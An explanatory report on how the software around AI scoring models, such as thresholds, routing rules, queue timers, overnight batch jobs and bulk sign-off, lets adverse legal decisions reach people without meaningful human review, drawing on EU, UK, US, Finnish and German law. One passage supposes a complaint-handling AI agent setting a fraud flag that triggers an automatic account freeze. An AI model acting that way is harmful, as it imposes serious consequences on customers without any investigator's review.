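# How rules engines and batch processing remove human review between AI models and legal decisions

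## How a model's output becomes a legal decision

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use AI models to estimate things about people, such as how likely a borrower is to default, whether a benefit claim looks irregular, or which job applicants resemble past successful hires. An estimate alone changes nothing for the person. Other software, most of it older and much simpler than the model, turns the estimate into a refusal, a debt or a dismissal. Whether anyone reviews the case before the decision goes out depends largely on that software.

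The decision path is the sequence from the data, through the model's output, to the act that changes someone's legal or practical position. A touchpoint is any step on this path where software passes on, changes, filters or carries out the output. A legal decision is a decision about a person that carries a legal duty, such as a duty to consider the case individually or to give reasons. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person.

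### One loan application

In an invented but ordinary example, a woman applies for a £6,000 loan on her bank's website on a Monday afternoon to replace her car. On Wednesday she gets a letter refusing the loan.

The path starts with data intake. A program copies her answers from the web form, requests her file from a credit reference agency and pulls a year of transactions from her current account. It then reduces these to a few dozen fields, such as monthly income, missed payments and months at her present address. This step can introduce errors. If her employer pays her in two instalments a month and the program looks for only one, it records half her income, and every later component uses that figure.

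The fields go to the model, a statistical program that developers have fitted to many thousands of earlier loans to find patterns that tend to precede default. The model produces a risk score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Her score is 74. Data protection law calls this step profiling, a term that covers any automated evaluation of things like a person's economic situation or reliability. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government innovation office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, splits automated decisions with significant effects into three stages: processing of personal data, profiling, and the decision itself. By that account, the bank has profiled her but has not yet made a decision.

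The score then goes to the rules engine, software that applies written if-then rules to case data and triggers an action. This bank's main rules approve an application if the score is below 50, send it to a person if the score is between 50 and 69, and decline it if the score is 70 or more. Each cut-off is a threshold, a score at which a rule sends a case to a different outcome or queue. The bank's risk committee chose 70 two years ago by weighing expected losses against lost business. Other rules don't use the model's score, such as one that declines anyone under 18. The engine compares the applicant's score of 74 with 70 and writes the status "declined" into her record. This step involves no learning or estimation.

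If she had scored 62, the engine would have put her application in the review queue. The bank's underwriters open cases from this queue one at a time, read the documents and choose an outcome. This is the only step where the bank's process is designed to have a person look at an application, and her application skipped it because of her score.

At two o'clock on Tuesday morning, the bank runs a batch job, which processes many cases together at a set time without a person handling each one. The job selects the 311 applications that have received the status "declined" since the previous run. For each one, it fills in a letter template, adds the standard paragraph for the reason code, and sends the file to a printing contractor. Each applicant is the first person to read anything about the outcome of their application, when they open the letter. The job also makes an account entry that closes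 the application, notes the refusal on the customer's record, and blocks a new application for 90 days. Other software in the bank can read that entry later, for example when the customer asks for a larger overdraft.

The path from model to decision varies. Some lenders answer within seconds and have no overnight run. Others have an employee handle every case after the model has run. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses this arrangement to illustrate a partly automated decision, in which an AI system assesses the customer's credit and a bank employee then decides whether to lend. Even then, the recommendation on the employee's screen already reflects automated steps that selected data and drew inferences from it, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data,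 points out. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats it as a mistake to assume that a supervising human makes a process non-automated.

### Why the software is older than the model

Organisations built nearly every part of this path before they had machine learning to put in it. Batch processing dates from the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s, when computer time was expensive and organisations saved up payroll and billing to run at night. Their motives were cost, volume and consistency, which have not changed much. A tax office that sends a million letters a year cannot pay someone to write each one. A written rule also gives two applicants with identical figures the same answer, which two clerks might not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, still lists these advantages in its draft guidance on automated decision-making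 (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026). It says automation brings quicker decisions on large volumes of information, criteria that an organisation can audit and improve, and a way for small firms to run larger operations. The ICO also warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

Attempts to put judgement into such systems are also old. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, which tried to reproduce a specialist's reasoning within a narrow field. They had some commercial success, but their true-or-false rules often did not fit messy facts, and experts had to supply all the knowledge by hand, which was slow and costly. Machine learning avoids this manual work by deriving patterns from past examples. In an early instance from the 1980s, a British medical school with more applicants than places developed a program to help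 sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as the examples. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

When a lender adopts a model, it often replaces only one part of its decision system. The model produces the score, which used to come from a points table based on factors such as home ownership and missed payments. The rule "decline if the score is 70 or more" and the batch job that prints the letters can stay unchanged.

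For this reason, neither regulator makes AI the test of whether a decision is automated. Under the ICO's draft, a system can fall under the rules without any AI or complex algorithm, and the EDPS includes systems that run on predefined rules. Many of the best-documented failures of automated administration involved fixed rules and no AI. These cases are still good evidence of how rules engines, batch jobs and automatic letters handle a model's output, because those components work the same way whatever produced the number. But they don't show how often a model's score is wrong, or whether staff defer to a model more readily than to a formula.

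### Four duties the law may attach

A refusal like the one in the example can trigger several legal duties. These are easy to confuse, and an organisation can meet one while failing another.

The most demanding requirement is that a human must decide. For example, if a UK lender bases a refusal partly on an applicant's health data, a person must consider her application before the lender turns it down, unless she has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision or a narrow legal ground applies.

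A weaker duty requires only that a human be available on request. It applies to an ordinary UK loan refusal that involves no health data or other sensitive information. Software may issue the refusal, and a person reviews it only if the applicant asks. The *Data Protection Act 2018* places an intermediate duty on British law-enforcement bodies. An authority that has to withhold the usual notice and safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person has asked.

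A duty to give reasons covers what the person learns about a decision and leaves open who or what made it. California is about to impose such a duty. *The ADM moment* (Min, 2026) lists an explanation of the outcome among the things businesses there must provide when they use automated technology for significant decisions, so an employer whose software rejects a job applicant will have to explain the rejection. Software can generate a true and specific explanation even if no one has reviewed the case.

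The duty to exercise a discretion falls mainly on public bodies. When a statute provides that a council "may" waive a charge in cases of hardship, courts in common-law countries expect the council to treat that as a real choice. The council can adopt a policy but must stay willing to depart from it in unusual cases. A rules engine with the line "refuse if savings exceed £6,000" applies the policy without error but cannot make exceptions. The bank in the example would not normally owe its applicant this duty, because it is broadly free to lend or not.

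### What the general laws require, and from when

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The UK used the same wording for Article 22 until this year, and *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), still quotes it. The article restricts such decisions but makes exceptions for those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, as the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* explains for the old UK text. A lender relying on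 contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

The article's scope depends largely on how "solely" is read. The preamble refers to decisions made "without any human intervention", which, read literally, would let a single keystroke by a clerk take a decision outside the article. LOTI and Shoosmiths instead cite guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines require the intervention to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. A solely automated decision is therefore one made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when someone considers the case and has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result before it takes effect. Regulators and courts have developed more detailed tests.

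The existing text of Article 22 still applies, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a plan to weaken Article 22 no longer appeared in a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own.

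The UK replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". They bar some of these decisions, chiefly those that use sensitive data such as health information. They allow other significant decisions to be fully automated, provided the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement.

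Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. For most systems, this does not require a person to decide every case. Credit assessment is on the high-risk list, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, but the obligation does not bind lenders' systems yet. The amending regulation, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only executes rules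 people have written, so the Act covers the bank's scoring model but probably not its rules engine taken alone.

In California, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with new rules from 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency gives this date in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed it in late November in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, adding that a Colorado law on the same subject takes effect that day. Besides explaining the outcome, businesses must give notice before use and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, according to Min. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that several commenters objected during the drafting that the definition could include spreadsheets,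 calculators and databases. The final definition is narrower. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes it as covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, where human involvement depends on what the reviewer understands, examines and has authority to change. Zweifel-Keegan adds that many automated systems may fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy statute does not cover them. Bank lending is largely exempt for this reason, since the statute excludes data that federal financial privacy law already governs.

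### Who refused the loan?

All these laws except the AI Act attach their duties to a "decision", which is hard to identify in the example. The UK GDPR does not define the word, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* gives it a broad meaning. In its other draft guidance, the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to misjudge whether a person was meaningfully involved at the right point.

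The risk committee that set the cutoff score at 70 had never heard of this applicant, and the developers built the model from data on other people's loans. The underwriters reviewed only the applications that the rules engine sent them, and it did not send hers. Someone in IT had scheduled the batch job years earlier to run at 2 a.m. Nothing malfunctioned, and the bank would correctly say that the refusal followed its lending policy, but it is unclear whether anyone decided her case.

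## How the surrounding software removes human review

In the example, two ordinary features of the bank's software let the refusal reach the applicant without human review. A threshold turned her score into an outcome, and a routing rule kept her application out of the underwriters' queue. Five other features can have the same effect: bulk sign-off, timers, batch jobs that run at the wrong moment, screens that reduce a case to a code, and later changes to rules or staffing. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. All seven features usually leave traces in ordinary records, but an organisation has to know which records to compare. Some of the best evidence comes from tax and credit-reporting systems that run on fixed rules without AI.

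### A threshold turns advice into an outcome

A model's score is advice as long as a person reads it and decides what to do. When software applies a rule to it instead, as when the bank's rules engine compared 74 with 70, the score determines the outcome. Every later program reads the status "declined" and ignores the score. An applicant who scored 70, a close call, has the same status as one who scored 99, so the program that prints the letters cannot distinguish between them.

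In the records, a system account changes the status, typically within a second or two of the score, and no employee is named. Across many cases, approvals usually decline gradually as risk rises if people weigh the scores, but stop abruptly at the cut-off if software applies a threshold.

In US tax law, this kind of automation can also remove the legal duty to review. A supervisor must approve many tax penalties in writing, but the statute exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". One such penalty applies when a taxpayer understates income tax by more than a set amount, which a program can determine by arithmetic. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court held that the exemption covers penalties that a computer program at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) determines without human review, according to the headnote in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds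 Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty*. A supervisor must therefore approve the penalty if an IRS examiner proposes it, but not if a program does. *Reform Penalty and Interest Provisions* (2024), by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, states that the agency imposes penalties electronically in the significant majority of cases because that is easier. The IRS program contained no AI, so the case doesn't show how often a model would be wrong, but it does show that a review duty can be worded so that an agency avoids it by leaving people out of the process.

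### Routing sends only some cases to people

The rules engine gives each case a queue code, and reviewers' screens show only cases with the code for human review. A bank can therefore truthfully say that its underwriters consider every application referred to them, even when they never see most of the applications it refuses. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions with several stages, points out that a process can have adequate human input in general and still automate the decision for some people. It adds that an early automated step can rule out certain outcomes before a person makes the final choice.

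In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement under which the student lender Earnest would pay $2.5 million and change its practices (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, which the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out in detail. Earnest's automated underwriting generally had three stages, which the company called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knock-out rules, which set criteria that applicants had to meet to be eligible. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used one of these rules to automatically refuse anyone who did not have at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit.

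The rule ran at the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Earnest employed underwriters, but giving them more time or authority would not have helped applicants whose files stopped at the prescreen stage. The rule was a plain eligibility test and needed no AI, although the lender used models at the same stages. Earnest has agreed not to use the rule again, either in its old form or inside a model. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a law firm's commentary on the settlement, concludes that a lender's duties apply at every automated stage that affects who advances, not only at the final underwriting decision.

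An organisation can find refusals that no person reviewed by checking which ones have no entry in the review queue's log. This check can still miss applicants rejected by a prescreen rule, because they may never get an application number and will then not be counted among declined applications.

### Bulk sign-off

In bulk sign-off, an employee approves many cases at once without opening each one. The software lists the cases with a proposed outcome beside each. The employee ticks "select all" and presses "confirm", and the software records the employee's name and the time against every case. Bulk sign-off is harder to spot than a threshold decision because each record looks like the work of a person. Patients have accused the US health insurer Cigna of having its doctors refuse claims this way.

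The practice often has a harmless use. A bank that waives a late fee for 5,000 customers after its website fails does not need to open each file, because the reason is the same for everyone and no customer is worse off. The practice becomes a problem when staff use the same button for refusals that depend on individual facts.

An obvious sign that an employee didn't review decisions individually is that many were logged under their name at almost the same time. A better sign is that the log has no record of the employee opening the file or viewing a document. Some older systems don't log views, so the pace of the decisions is the only evidence. For example, an employee who confirmed 400 refusals in ten minutes spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each.

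### A timer decides cases nobody opened

Queues have deadlines so that people don't wait indefinitely. The software gives each case a deadline when it enters the queue, and a scheduled job applies a default outcome to overdue cases each night. The default matters more than the length of the deadline. Passing overdue cases to a manager protects applicants from delay, but declining them automatically means that applicants are refused whenever there are too few staff to review their cases in time.

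Some timers set a deadline for the person affected instead of the organisation's staff. In *Walquist*, the IRS sent the taxpayers a letter that gave them 30 days to respond. They did not respond, and the IRS then issued a notice of deficiency, its formal determination that they owed more tax, according to a commentary in Tax Notes. Another commentary in Tax Notes explains that the software in that case takes many returns from receipt to closing with "minimal to no tax examiner involvement". The case is a weak example of harm, because the taxpayers went to the Tax Court in time and received a further penalty for arguing points that it found frivolous. But when the timer expires, the software takes the same next step whether the person has no defence, has moved house or cannot follow the letter. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar timer, also without AI, to find fraud when claimants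 did not answer its questions.

Cases that a timer closed are recognizable in the data. They tend to share a closing reason such as "expired" or "no response", and they are all the same age, to the day, when they close. Most close very early in the morning, when the batch job runs.

### Ten thousand applications

Thresholds, routing and timers usually operate together, and their combined effect is easy to miss in the figures managers see. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications in a month. Its rules engine approves 5,000, declines 2,000 and refers 3,000 to underwriters. The underwriters open 2,100 of these, approve 1,000 and decline 1,100. A batch job declines the other 900 when their deadline passes.

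| What happens to the application | Applications | Approved | Declined | Declined after a person opened the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules engine approves | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules engine declines | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Underwriter opens the referral | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Referral times out | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,100 |

The lender can truthfully report that its staff reviewed 70% of referrals, since they opened 2,100 out of 3,000. For the people it refused, the relevant figure is review coverage, the share of adverse decisions that a person meaningfully considered before they took effect. That share was 1,100 out of 4,000, or 27.5%. Nobody had considered the other 2,900 refusals. The 70% figure is much higher because it leaves out everyone the threshold declined and counts the 1,000 reviews that ended in approval.

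Coverage reaches 27.5% only if the underwriters properly considered every file they opened. If they merely clicked through 400 of the 1,100 declines, coverage falls to 700 out of 4,000, or 17.5%.

The timer also rejects some applicants an underwriter would have approved, and neither percentage counts them. The underwriters approved about 48% of the referrals they opened. If the 900 that timed out were similar, underwriters would have approved roughly 430 of them. They may not have been similar, since staff with a long queue often take the easy cases first. The lender cannot find out from its own decisions, because no underwriter reviewed those files.

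### A batch job acts first, or undoes the review later

A reviewer and a batch job often work on the same record at different times, so the job can act before the review is finished. Suppose an underwriter opens a provisionally declined loan application at 4 p.m., emails the applicant for a payslip and goes home. At 2 a.m., the letter job selects every record with the status "declined" and sends the refusal, because it doesn't check whether a review is open. The next day the payslip arrives and the underwriter approves the loan, but the refusal is already in the post and on the customer's file. The underwriter did consider the case, but too late to count as meaningful involvement before the decision took effect. Comparing the date of each letter with the date of the review note reveals such cases.

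Software can also undo a human review that happened in time. For example, an employee corrects a fact in one of the two systems that store it. That night a data sync, a program that keeps the two copies identical, overwrites the correction with the old value from the other system.

A version of this problem is well documented in credit files. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2025) found that the credit reference agency Equifax, in some instances, let the lenders and debt collectors that supply its data submit batch files that wrongly overwrote information it might already have corrected. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month from people who think their file is wrong. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, which concern rules and batch processing and involve no AI.

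Deleted errors could also return. Equifax's general policy was to suppress a deleted item, which hid it from credit reports but kept a marker meant to stop it from returning. In some circumstances, the company erased the item completely, leaving no marker. A marker blocked a new record only if certain fields matched the old one exactly or almost exactly. A collector that bought a disputed debt from a lender could get past the block by submitting the debt under its own name. Equifax had no dispute code for an error that had returned, so its staff processed the complaint as if the company had never corrected the error. Its policy was to presume a complaint frivolous if the person had disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new information.

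If the database keeps a field's history, it will show an employee changing the value and a system account changing it back. A database that stores only current values keeps no record of the sync overwriting the correction. The fault would do the same damage if a model used the data. For example, a lender's model would score a restored debt without any information that someone had once removed it.

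### The screen reduces the case to a code

A reviewer with the time and authority to change a result can still lack the facts. The CFPB found that Equifax's dispute process lost facts by reducing people's explanations to codes. If someone sent a letter and supporting papers explaining that a debt belonged to a relative with the same name, an employee would translate the letter into one or two numeric codes. Equifax's procedures encouraged staff to pick from a small set of generic ones. People who complained online chose from ready-made descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. For most disputes about debts, Equifax then sent the codes to the company that had reported the debt, along with any documents and sometimes a short note, which was occasionally garbled.

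That company replied with a two-digit code meaning either that the information was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The company had no way to explain what it had checked. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the answer without any review in the vast majority of disputes. Equifax staff did not look at most of the documents people had submitted online, although Equifax policy required them to. US law requires a credit reference agency to consider all the relevant information a person submits. Even an employee who wanted to review the answer could not have judged from the two-digit code alone whether it was right.

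The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that codes distorted the reasons Earnest gave applicants. Employees who declined an application by hand chose a reason from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu omitted educational factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into how it reached that decision. These allegations concern the duty to give reasons more than the duty to have a person decide, but they also bear on human review, because an employee who could not explain a decline was in no position to correct it.

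If a few catch-all codes account for most cases, that suggests the recorded reasons are shaped by the options on the menu, particularly if the free-text field beside them is usually empty. Another check is to compare the model's most heavily weighted inputs with the reasons on the menu. If an input often lowers scores but has no matching reason code, some of the recorded reasons are bound to be wrong.

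### A later change empties the review step

A review step can work well at first and involve almost no review three years later, even if nobody decides to end it. In the lender's case, the cause might be staffing. If each underwriter can open 300 files a month, ten underwriters can open all 3,000 referrals. If three leave and the lender does not replace them, the other seven can open only 2,100, and the timer declines the remaining 900. No rule has changed, and the written procedure still provides for a person to review every referral.

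Suppose a manager sees the backlog and lowers the decline threshold, so that 600 of the referrals become automatic refusals. The underwriters receive 2,400 files and still open 2,100, so the review rate in the management report rises from 70% to 87.5%. The threshold now declines 2,600 applicants and the timer 300. If the underwriters approve and decline as many as before, total refusals stay at 4,000 and review coverage stays at 27.5%. Applicants who are still referred are more likely to have their files reviewed, but only because the 600 whom the threshold now refuses have lost any chance of a review. A new version of the model can have much the same effect if its scores run a few points higher than the old version's and the threshold is unchanged.

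Modern rules engines let lenders change credit policy quickly. Alloy, which sells decision software to lenders, quotes a manager at Earnest on its marketing page as saying that simple changes once took four to six weeks and now take three to six days. Alloy presents it as an advantage that risk teams no longer need engineers to make these changes, and it is one, because a lender can also withdraw a bad rule within days. But faster changes leave less time to ask how they will affect the review queue, unless the lender's procedure requires that check.

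Staff also have to follow the procedure. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. The Attorney General alleged that the officer never received one. Earnest's written policies also required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation, yet until 2018 underwriters could depart from it at their own discretion and had no set practice for recording why.

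That discretion was part of the complaint. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages. According to the complaint, Earnest also designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from its earlier student-loan refinancing, so the new scores could reproduce the effects of the old discretion. More human involvement would not have cured these faults. The settlement requires controls on overrides, annual fair-lending tests, and four years of records on every decision, but it does not require a person to consider each refusal. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its knock-out rules that lists each rule's threshold and when it was in use.

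An inventory like that helps an organisation detect this last mechanism. With dated rules, dated model versions and monthly staff numbers, it can check whether referrals fell, or expiries rose, just after one of these changed. Without the dates, it can see only a gradual decline in human review with no apparent cause.

### How often developers leave room for a person

Public source code gives a different sample from settlements and court cases, which concern organisations that got into trouble. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) drew 16 keywords, such as healthcare, finance and automated hiring, from the EU AI Act's descriptions of high-risk systems. They searched for these among the topic labels on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 12,523 projects written mainly in Python. They kept the 173 that depend on transformers, a popular library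 for running machine-learning models, and read them by hand, tracing the code from where it calls the model to where it uses the result.

In 45 of the 173 projects, the software used the model to automate decisions. Of these, 36 were fully automated and nine included a person. One medical project, for example, flags certain diagnoses from images and pauses until a health professional confirms or rejects the model's answer. One of the driving projects sends the model's output straight to the throttle and brakes.

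Forty of the 45 process the model's output before acting on it, and only five use it raw. Arshid and colleagues sort this processing into five kinds, and a project can use several:

- 13 projects put the output into a fixed format, for example by extracting one value from a paragraph of text.
- 11 check it against expert rules, such as a ban on prescribing two incompatible drugs together.
- Nine evaluate the result and run the model again to improve it.
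- Nine have several models consult one another and settle on an answer.
- Seven act only above a confidence threshold. A phishing detector might block an email only if the probability that it is malicious exceeds 80%.

All five checks can catch errors, but none involves a person. Checking that an answer is well formed or within limits is different from considering someone's circumstances.

The researchers also found that 25 of the 45 projects potentially breached the terms of use of a model they used. Fourteen of those projects used OpenAI's GPT models, whose usage policy prohibited the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The other models' terms mostly concerned unlicensed professional practice or reliance on the output as medical or financial advice.

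The 45 projects include 20 that produce recommendations, and since only nine projects have a person in the loop, at least 11 of the 36 "fully automated" ones merely recommend something. The paper also treats the AI Act as requiring a human in the loop for all 45. Article 14 requires only that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and a keyword such as "agriculture" or "blockchain" does not make a project high-risk in law. Most of the 45 concern healthcare or driving, and none came from the banking or hiring searches. A hospital or company that adopted the code could also add its own human check. Still, the study establishes that even small projects normally put software between the model and the act, and that the developers of most of these projects did not build in a step for a person.

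### AI agents add touchpoints

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own next steps. It carries them out with tools that connect it to other software, such as email, a customer database or a payment system. An agent can use these tools to set off workflows that an organisation built long before it had any agents.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent update customer records while handling complaints, including a "suspected fraud" field that previously only the bank's fraud investigators used. A nightly job freezes every account on which that field is set. The agent reads an angry email about an unknown payment and sets the field, and by morning the account is frozen. Nobody changed the freezing rule or approved freezing accounts without an investigator's review. The job was safe only because its programmers could assume that an investigator had looked at the case. Older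 systems contain many such assumptions because, for decades, a completed field was good evidence that an employee had filled it in.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its work on agents, points out that agents are designed to operate with limited human involvement, and that as oversight shrinks, harm may last longer before anyone notices it. Multiple opaque tool calls can make it much harder to tell where a decision is made. Because an agent takes more actions to reach a goal, a person may have fewer opportunities to step in. An agent can also write a false statement into a database, from which it spreads to later stages of a decision. The regulator describes one control that makes the agent ask permission for actions above a limit, such as a maximum purchase price. This helps with the largest actions, but the limit also acts as a routing rule, so nobody sees the actions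 below it.

Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The regulator then asked companies for evidence on agents by 20 November, including on logging and who is legally responsible for the data. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Logging matters because everything an agent does through an employee's login is recorded under that employee's name, so the bank can no longer tell from its records which accounts a person examined.

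## The view that people decide when they set the rules

Nobody at the bank looked at the applicant's file before the refusal went out. On one view of what the law should require, that is acceptable if people had already decided, in a clear enough rule, how to treat someone in her position. Officials or managers exercise judgement once, when they write the rule, and software then applies it to everyone. On two other views, the law should require more, or something different, but Finland, Germany and the United States have each enacted a version of this one.

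The view is strongest when the alternative is thousands of separate judgements that nobody compares. Suppose 60 caseworkers at an employment office decide whether jobseekers' travel costs to interviews are "reasonable". One pays for a taxi if the claimant mentions a bad knee, and another wants a doctor's letter. The office then publishes a rule that it refunds bus and train fares in full, and pays 40p a mile for driving if public transport would take more than 90 minutes. Two people with the same journey now get the same money, and claimants can check whether the office followed the rule. Before the software goes live, staff can run last year's 20,000 claims through it and read those with different results. If a court later finds the 90-minute condition unlawful, the office can change one line and recalculate every affected claim, whereas with 60 caseworkers it would have to reopen the files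 to learn what each decision relied on.

In principle, automation also benefits unusual cases, because staff get more time for those that need individual consideration. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's Legal Register Centre, gives this as a reason for automating.

The privacy managers Kalev and Vranjanin take the argument further in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* They argue that if an employer advertises a job that needs three years' experience and software filters out everyone with less, the hiring manager made the decision and the software only executed it. They conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR should not apply to any process whose logic is fully traceable and follows a flowchart. Otherwise, they add, an email service that rejects a wrong password might be making an automated decision. The password example is weak, because Article 22 covers only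 decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The hiring example is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the rejected candidate needs no protection. Finland's parliament accepted that people can decide in advance, but it attached a long list of duties to doing so.

### Finland's conditions

Finnish authorities automated decisions for years before the law authorised it, according to a report from the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024). In November 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the tax administration's automated procedure unlawful because no sufficiently precise legislation supported it. The legislation that followed took effect on 1 May 2023. It relies on the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises, so it treats a decision made by rule as an automated decision rather than a human one. It covers public administration, including private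 bodies that carry out public tasks, but not ordinary commercial decisions such as the bank's.

*Administrative law* (2003), the text of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act in the official legal database Finlex, sets out the main conditions. An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The Finnish Government's bill for the reform, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), gives a tax deduction as an example of the second condition. An official judges whether the taxpayer's reasons support the deduction and enters the answer, and the software completes the assessment.

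Before fully automating decisions, the authority must identify "type cases", which are recurring cases that are alike in every relevant feature and that the authority believes it should always decide the same way. The statute need not be precise. If officials have a settled practice for applying a vague provision, they can turn that practice into a rule, for example by treating income above a fixed sum as always meeting a condition.

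The software must follow "processing rules", which the legislation defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The bill explains that this wording excludes methods based on probability, such as machine learning. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, therefore uses no learning AI in its automated decisions. The restriction applies to the decision that closes the case. Authorities may still use other software to help an official investigate or to draft a decision, so a model's output could inform an official's decision.

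An authority that signs off decisions in bulk must still meet these conditions. Under the bill, a case counts as decided by a person only if that person goes through the substance of the decision and checks that it is correct, so a decision that receives purely formal approval is still automated.

A companion act, Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), contains the duties to keep records. An authority must document its rules clearly enough to demonstrate that they are lawful. The documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person concerned and gives reasons. A named person checks their legality, then approves and dates them. Before release and whenever the procedure changes, the authority must verify that the software matches the documents. It must then monitor the results, correct without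 delay any error that could affect a decision, and record the error and its effects. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules it applied in each case and at which stages a person took part.

Somebody must also formally take responsibility for the automation. The authority must issue a "deployment decision" that gives the legal grounds for the automation and identifies who approved it, and publish it on its website. Each person who receives an automated decision must be told that it was automated and where to find the deployment decision.

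That person must also be able to demand a full correction free of charge, normally within 30 days, unless the decision simply granted what she asked for. Under the general act, software may not decide the correction request. The authority normally cannot enforce the decision until it is final, with exceptions that include matters needing immediate enforcement. A person can therefore often get a human review before an adverse decision takes practical effect. Other legislation can depart from the general act, and Finnish Customs has started to use automation for some review requests. But Customs does not automate sanctions, although the general act would allow it to do so where a fixed formula determines them.

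### Germany lets a risk system choose the returns that officials see

Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue income tax assessments with no official involved. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows this unless the case gives reason for an official to handle it. The return must have a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should look at, and an entry there takes the return, at least in part, out of full automation.

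Otherwise, under section 88(5), a risk management system sorts most of the returns. It sends those it flags to officials, who can also select others themselves. The tax authorities must examine a random sample too, and regularly check that the system still works properly.

The tax authorities must not publish details of the system where that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew, for example, that deductions above €2,000 triggered a review, they could claim €1,990 instead. But this secrecy means that taxpayers can't read the rules that determine whether anyone looks at their returns, even though they can read the law that sets their tax. The provision also doesn't require people to write the sorting rules by hand, so the system could include a learned model. The view that people decide when they set the rules therefore fits German law well on calculating tax, but rather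 badly on choosing which returns people review.

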